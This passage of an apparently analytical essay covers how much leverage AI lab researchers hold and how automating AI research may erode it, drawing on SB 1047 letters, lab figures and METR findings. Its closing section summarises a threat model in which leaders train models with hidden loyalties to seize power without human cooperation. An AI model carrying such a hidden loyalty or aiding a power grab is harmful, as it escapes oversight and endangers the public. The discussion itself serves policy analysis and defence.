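*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that the bill's sponsors claimed the support of 77% of California voters. Comparing that figure with the 2% at OpenAI doesn't show that lab staff were much less concerned than the public. Pollsters ask a sample of people and count the answers on both sides, while organisers of a letter count only supporters who hear about it, accept its exact wording and are willing to add their names. Opponents of SB 1047 also collected signatures, for *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*.

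Fear reduces the number of employees who speak out publicly. Many of Anthropic's researchers seem to have agreed with Coxon in private, but only a few said so publicly. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day were anonymous, even though several of their bosses had signed.

Social pressure can raise the count instead, as some of OpenAI's employees said it did in November 2023. The two effects can easily reverse the order of two labs. Suppose each has 1,000 employees:

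| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who agree with the letter | 400 | 200 |
| What happens | Half of them hear about it in time, and a quarter of those dare to sign | Managers sign first, 150 supporters follow, and 50 others sign so as not to stand out |
| Signatures | 50, or 5% | 200, or 20% |

Lab B would look four times as worried as Lab A, although only half as many of its employees agree.

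The SB 1047 letter is still good evidence that a few dozen people wanted regulation enough to contradict their employers. We can infer almost nothing from it about the employees who did not sign, because they may have opposed the bill, feared for their jobs or never read it.

### Should researchers have this power?

Critics of staff power point out that nobody elected the researchers. If a hundred specialists could stop a project that an elected government wanted, they would have more influence over it than millions of voters. The researchers are also much richer than most people, live mostly in a few cities and have unusual beliefs about AI. Many own shares whose value depends on the decisions they want to influence.

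Curi reports that policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. Any deal a company makes with the government, a rival or another country may also need its leading scientists' approval, so an official who negotiates with the chief executive cannot be sure that the company will keep to it.

Defenders of staff power reply that nobody elected the executives either, and that at several labs the founders can outvote all other shareholders. Executives have legal duties that an informal group of researchers lacks, and a court can hold them responsible for breaking the law. But those duties mostly protect shareholders, who may gain from a risk that everybody else bears. Staff who resist such a risk stop the company's leaders from deciding alone, although this does not make the company democratic.

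The complaint about unreliable companies is also weaker than it looks, because executives have changed their own positions in response to safety incidents and political backlash. A company could therefore be inconsistent even if its researchers kept quiet. A government might get a more durable agreement by consulting the researchers earlier, since they would have to carry it out.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that staff pressure is valuable because AI is moving faster than legislation. He thinks companies respond to it partly because they fear their employees will decide they are "the bad guys". His main example is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and privately circulated in 2026. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could have asked a court to halt dangerous training. The secretary would have had to go to one court in Washington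 and prove an imminent risk, and each order would have expired after 45 days. States would also have lost the power to require labs to publish their safety plans.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws after people attacked it online. Wiblin urged its employees to push for more, because the company still had not agreed to let states halt training. He offers no evidence that staff brought about the promise. But his example shows that a lab may help write the laws meant to restrain it, so internal criticism would still be needed after a law passed.

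### Vetoes and disclosures

These objections are much stronger against a staff veto than against disclosure, because employees who report a danger are informing a decision that somebody else will make.

| Objection | Against a staff veto | Against disclosure to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody elected them | Strong | Weak, because a public official decides what to do |
| They are unrepresentative | Strong | Limited to which dangers they notice and report |
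| They have money at stake | Strong | Moderate, because it may keep them quiet or colour a report, but the regulator can check the facts |
| They make companies unreliable partners | Strong | Weak, unless they reveal official secrets |

An individual's refusal to do certain work falls between the two. An employee needs no mandate to quit or turn down a task, since she decides only for herself. Her refusal is a veto only if the company cannot find anyone else to do the work, or if enough of her colleagues also refuse.

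Disclosure could also reveal trade secrets to rivals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommended a dedicated government hotline or office that could handle such information securely. This would help protect trade secrets that employees report privately, but not those they have already posted online.

Some people who distrust AI regulation accept this kind of staff power. LawAI notes that the venture capitalist Martin Casado and the policy analyst Dean Ball reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as California's SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had led an effort to stop states from regulating AI, introduced the House version of the federal whistleblower bill.

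## Will staff keep their leverage as AI does more of the research?

Researchers may not have a veto over their lab for much longer, whether or not they should have one. Their threat to leave is effective only if the research would stop without them. If AI systems could continue the research without them, a lab could let them leave and lose little.

### The ten researchers again

The invented lab was worth 100 with its ten researchers and nothing without them, so when they bargained as a group they got half, 50. Suppose that, with AI, the lab would still be worth 40 without them. They can then threaten to take away only 60, so their joint share falls to half of that, 30. If the lab would be worth 80 without them, their share falls to 10.

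If a rival has similar AI and the team's value to it falls in the same proportion, its offer also drops, from 80 to 48 and then to 16.

| The lab's value without the team | Team's share with no other offer | Rival's offer | Team's share with that offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 to 90 |
| 40 | 30 | 48 | 48 to 54 |
| 80 | 10 | 16 | 16 to 18 |

The lower figures in the last column apply if the lab only has to match the rival, and the higher figures apply if the two sides split whatever they gain by staying together.

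The team would lose its influence over policy before it lost all its pay. With a share of 50, the ten could give up 30 in pay to make the lab cancel a military contract worth 30. With a share of 30, they would have to work for nothing to get the same result. Once the lab is worth 80 without them, it would lose only 20 if they all quit, so it would rather lose them than the contract.

A lab can also gain from automating because it weakens the staff's bargaining position, even if the research gets no better. Suppose the lab and its staff each get 50 of a total of 100. The lab then spends 15 on AI that adds nothing to that total but would keep the lab worth 40 if everyone left. It now pays its staff 30 instead of 50, so it ends up with 55 after paying for the AI. Of the 20 that the staff lose, the lab gains 5 and the other 15 is wasted.

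In all these calculations, the lab is worth at most 100 with its staff. But if AI makes the same ten people twice as productive, so that the lab is worth 200 with them and 40 without them, their share rises to 80. Their leverage depends on how much the lab would lose without them, which is harder to observe than how much work AI does.

### What the labs have measured

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the labs, which have an interest in looking advanced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this last figure almost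 certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, rating its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it operated without people.

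OpenAI also announced that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

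OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers it could replace. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

### What outsiders have found

The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from August to October. It had access to data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

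Both numbers are uncertain. METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

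METR's most useful finding about leverage came from Anthropic's staff, who told it that research was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through AI working entirely alone. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Employees with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those estimates little weight, partly because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

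Lab employees may exaggerate how much AI helps, but a company can also be slow to admit how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Public tests measure how well AI does research without relying on a lab's internal records, but they cover only parts of the job. CORE-Bench gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. Reproducing a paper is useful, but it does not involve deciding what is worth studying. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,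 concluded that existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of that evidence came from patchy voluntary disclosures.

### Why a share of code is not a share of bargaining power

A lab might have ten equally valuable projects. AI writes 80% of the code for each one, while researchers choose the question, fix what goes wrong and decide whether to believe the result. If all the researchers left, the lab would finish none of the projects and be worth almost nothing, even though AI writes most of the code.

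At another lab, AI can complete eight of the ten projects on its own and contributes nothing to the other two. AI again writes 80% of the code, but this lab could still complete eight projects if everyone left. Its researchers have lost most of their leverage, while those at the first lab have lost hardly any.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI looked much more like the first lab. The 26% figure does not mean Anthropic could continue 26% of its research without staff, because people still start and supervise the tasks that Claude leads. The share of work that needs no human involvement would be a better guide to staff leverage, and Anthropic put that share at zero.

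But a lab can also replace a researcher with a less experienced person who uses AI. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If newcomers can get this help from an AI agent, they depend less on colleagues who have spent years learning how the company's systems work, and those colleagues become easier to replace.

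Asking colleagues for help less often might also weaken the ties that staff need to organise. One Anthropic employee said work used to run on small favours, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". That is one person's impression, and nobody has studied whether the change makes it harder for staff to act together.

AI could make short strikes less effective well before it makes researchers unnecessary. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the researchers walked out for a week, many of those agents could presumably continue their existing tasks. They would be much less useful after several months, when the lab needed new ideas and nobody had repaired the failed experiments. Staff might therefore have to strike for longer, and lose more pay, to do the same damage.

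### More leverage for fewer people

Automation can also make some people harder to replace. Suppose a project takes a researcher 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of judgement. If AI reduces the coding to almost nothing, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take, so the lab loses five projects instead of one if she leaves.

OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

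In the bargaining model, suppose AI takes over the work of eight of the ten researchers, but the lab is worth nothing if either of the other two leaves. If those two bargain separately, they get 33 each under Stole and Zwiebel's rule, or about 67 between them. Before, all ten together got 35 by bargaining separately and 50 as a group. The eight replaced researchers now get nothing, and the other two would lose money by forming a union with them, or even with each other.

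So a lab could come to depend on fewer people even as its staff as a whole mattered less. Key-person risk would rise, and pay for those few might rise with it. An outsider could easily mistake record offers to a few researchers for evidence that staff in general were powerful.

Both labs say that people still choose the research priorities, and OpenAI adds that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The few staff who remain may be the ones who make these decisions. Many of them are managers or executives, who are less likely to oppose the company's plans and have weaker legal protection in the United States if they do.

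A person who does an essential task is not always hard to replace. Somebody must approve a large training run, but if that person refuses, the company can give the job to a colleague who will agree. Choosing good research directions is a rarer skill, so people who do it well have much more leverage.

It is uncertain how long that skill will remain rare. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that could see how each session ended preferred the model's idea to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time. AI's judgement seems to be improving, but these results don't show that it matches a good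 researcher's.

Anthropic checks all its agents' actions with an automated monitor, and another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. The few security staff who read them could prevent a disaster, but training would not stop if they resigned. They therefore have leverage only if managers want their work done, or if a law or an important customer requires it.

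### How long might staff leverage last?

In the spring of 2026, Lovely thought AI workers' power was near its peak. He assumed they would lose it once AI could fully automate AI research, because labs could then buy chips instead of employing their most expensive people. He had heard growing talk that this might happen in 2026 but expected it to take longer. He thought staff could influence whether their bosses signed a Pentagon contract, but even at the peak of their power they probably could not persuade them to give up automation.

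In Astral Codex Ten late in 2026, Scott Alexander warned lab staff that self-improving AI could start making them obsolete "as soon as next year", though he did not say how likely he thought the 2027 date was. He assumes that leading researchers will be almost irreplaceable until then. That may be true of a dozen top researchers, but ordinary researchers could lose leverage sooner, as AI makes it easier to train people to replace them.

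According to a bleaker forecast from early 2026, people who cared about safety had about twelve months to use their influence. It was based on the assumptions that safety researchers would be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months and that labs would put growth before safety once they answered to public shareholders. It also included the supposition that AI could already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's job, but this figure wasn't based on a measurement.

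There is some evidence that AI can do parts of safety research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-size models.

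The bleak forecast probably oversimplifies the position of staff. Safety researchers have allies among the people who make models more capable. If those allies would leave a lab that neglected safety, managers have a reason to keep the safety staff even after AI can do much of the safety research.

None of the three forecasts based its date on METR's November findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi argued that a naive extrapolation from those findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw, with low confidence, no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

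Extrapolation could mislead in either direction. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Anthropic, on the other hand, admits that more computing power and data might not produce good research judgement, and that chips and electricity might run short. It considers a stall unlikely, but one at today's level would leave labs dependent on human judgement for much longer.

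The most direct test of staff leverage would be to measure how much progress a lab makes while its researchers are away. A lab could do this during a holiday week, or ask one team not to intervene in its agents' work for a month. No lab appears to have published such a test. Until one does, forecasts of leverage rest mainly on guesses about when AI will automate research. A few staff could also keep their leverage longer than most.

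Researchers who expect to lose their leverage have good reason to seek concessions that would last after it is gone. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons after employees protested against Project Maven, but it dropped the promise less than seven years later. A company could break such a promise even more easily if it no longer needed the people who had demanded it. A law, or a contract that outsiders can enforce, would be harder to undo.

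### Leaders who no longer need their staff

Automation could also remove a protection for people outside the labs. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to build what the plan requires. If AI systems can do all these jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

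Davidson and colleagues were especially worried about leaders of AI companies and governments. These leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. They could train a model with a hidden loyalty, which might persist after armies and government departments adopted the model. They could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves, leaving everyone else with weaker defences.

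Suppose a lab's chief executive wants a model that secretly favours him. Today he would probably need several researchers to prepare the data, run the training and keep quiet about odd test results. Any of them could refuse or tell the authorities. If AI agents did all of this, he would not need his staff's cooperation, and they might never learn about the plan. Whistleblower laws would not help much then, because they protect people who know about a danger.

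Staff are an imperfect check on a chief executive, as OpenAI's employees showed when they brought Altman back. A lab's leader would also face rivals, courts and the state, and would still rely on people to run power stations and data centres. Someone who controlled a lab would still be far from controlling a country, though less so if the country's armed forces depended on the lab's models.

The models might refuse to help, but a leader who controlled their training could try to train them to comply. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues did not want to rely on the goodwill of whoever runs a lab. They recommended firm rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them to itself.

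The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September could do some of this work. METR's investigators saw evidence at Anthropic that the company later cut from their report, so evaluators may notice an abuse that the public could not. To check a lab's leaders, they would also need the right to report such an abuse without the leaders' permission.
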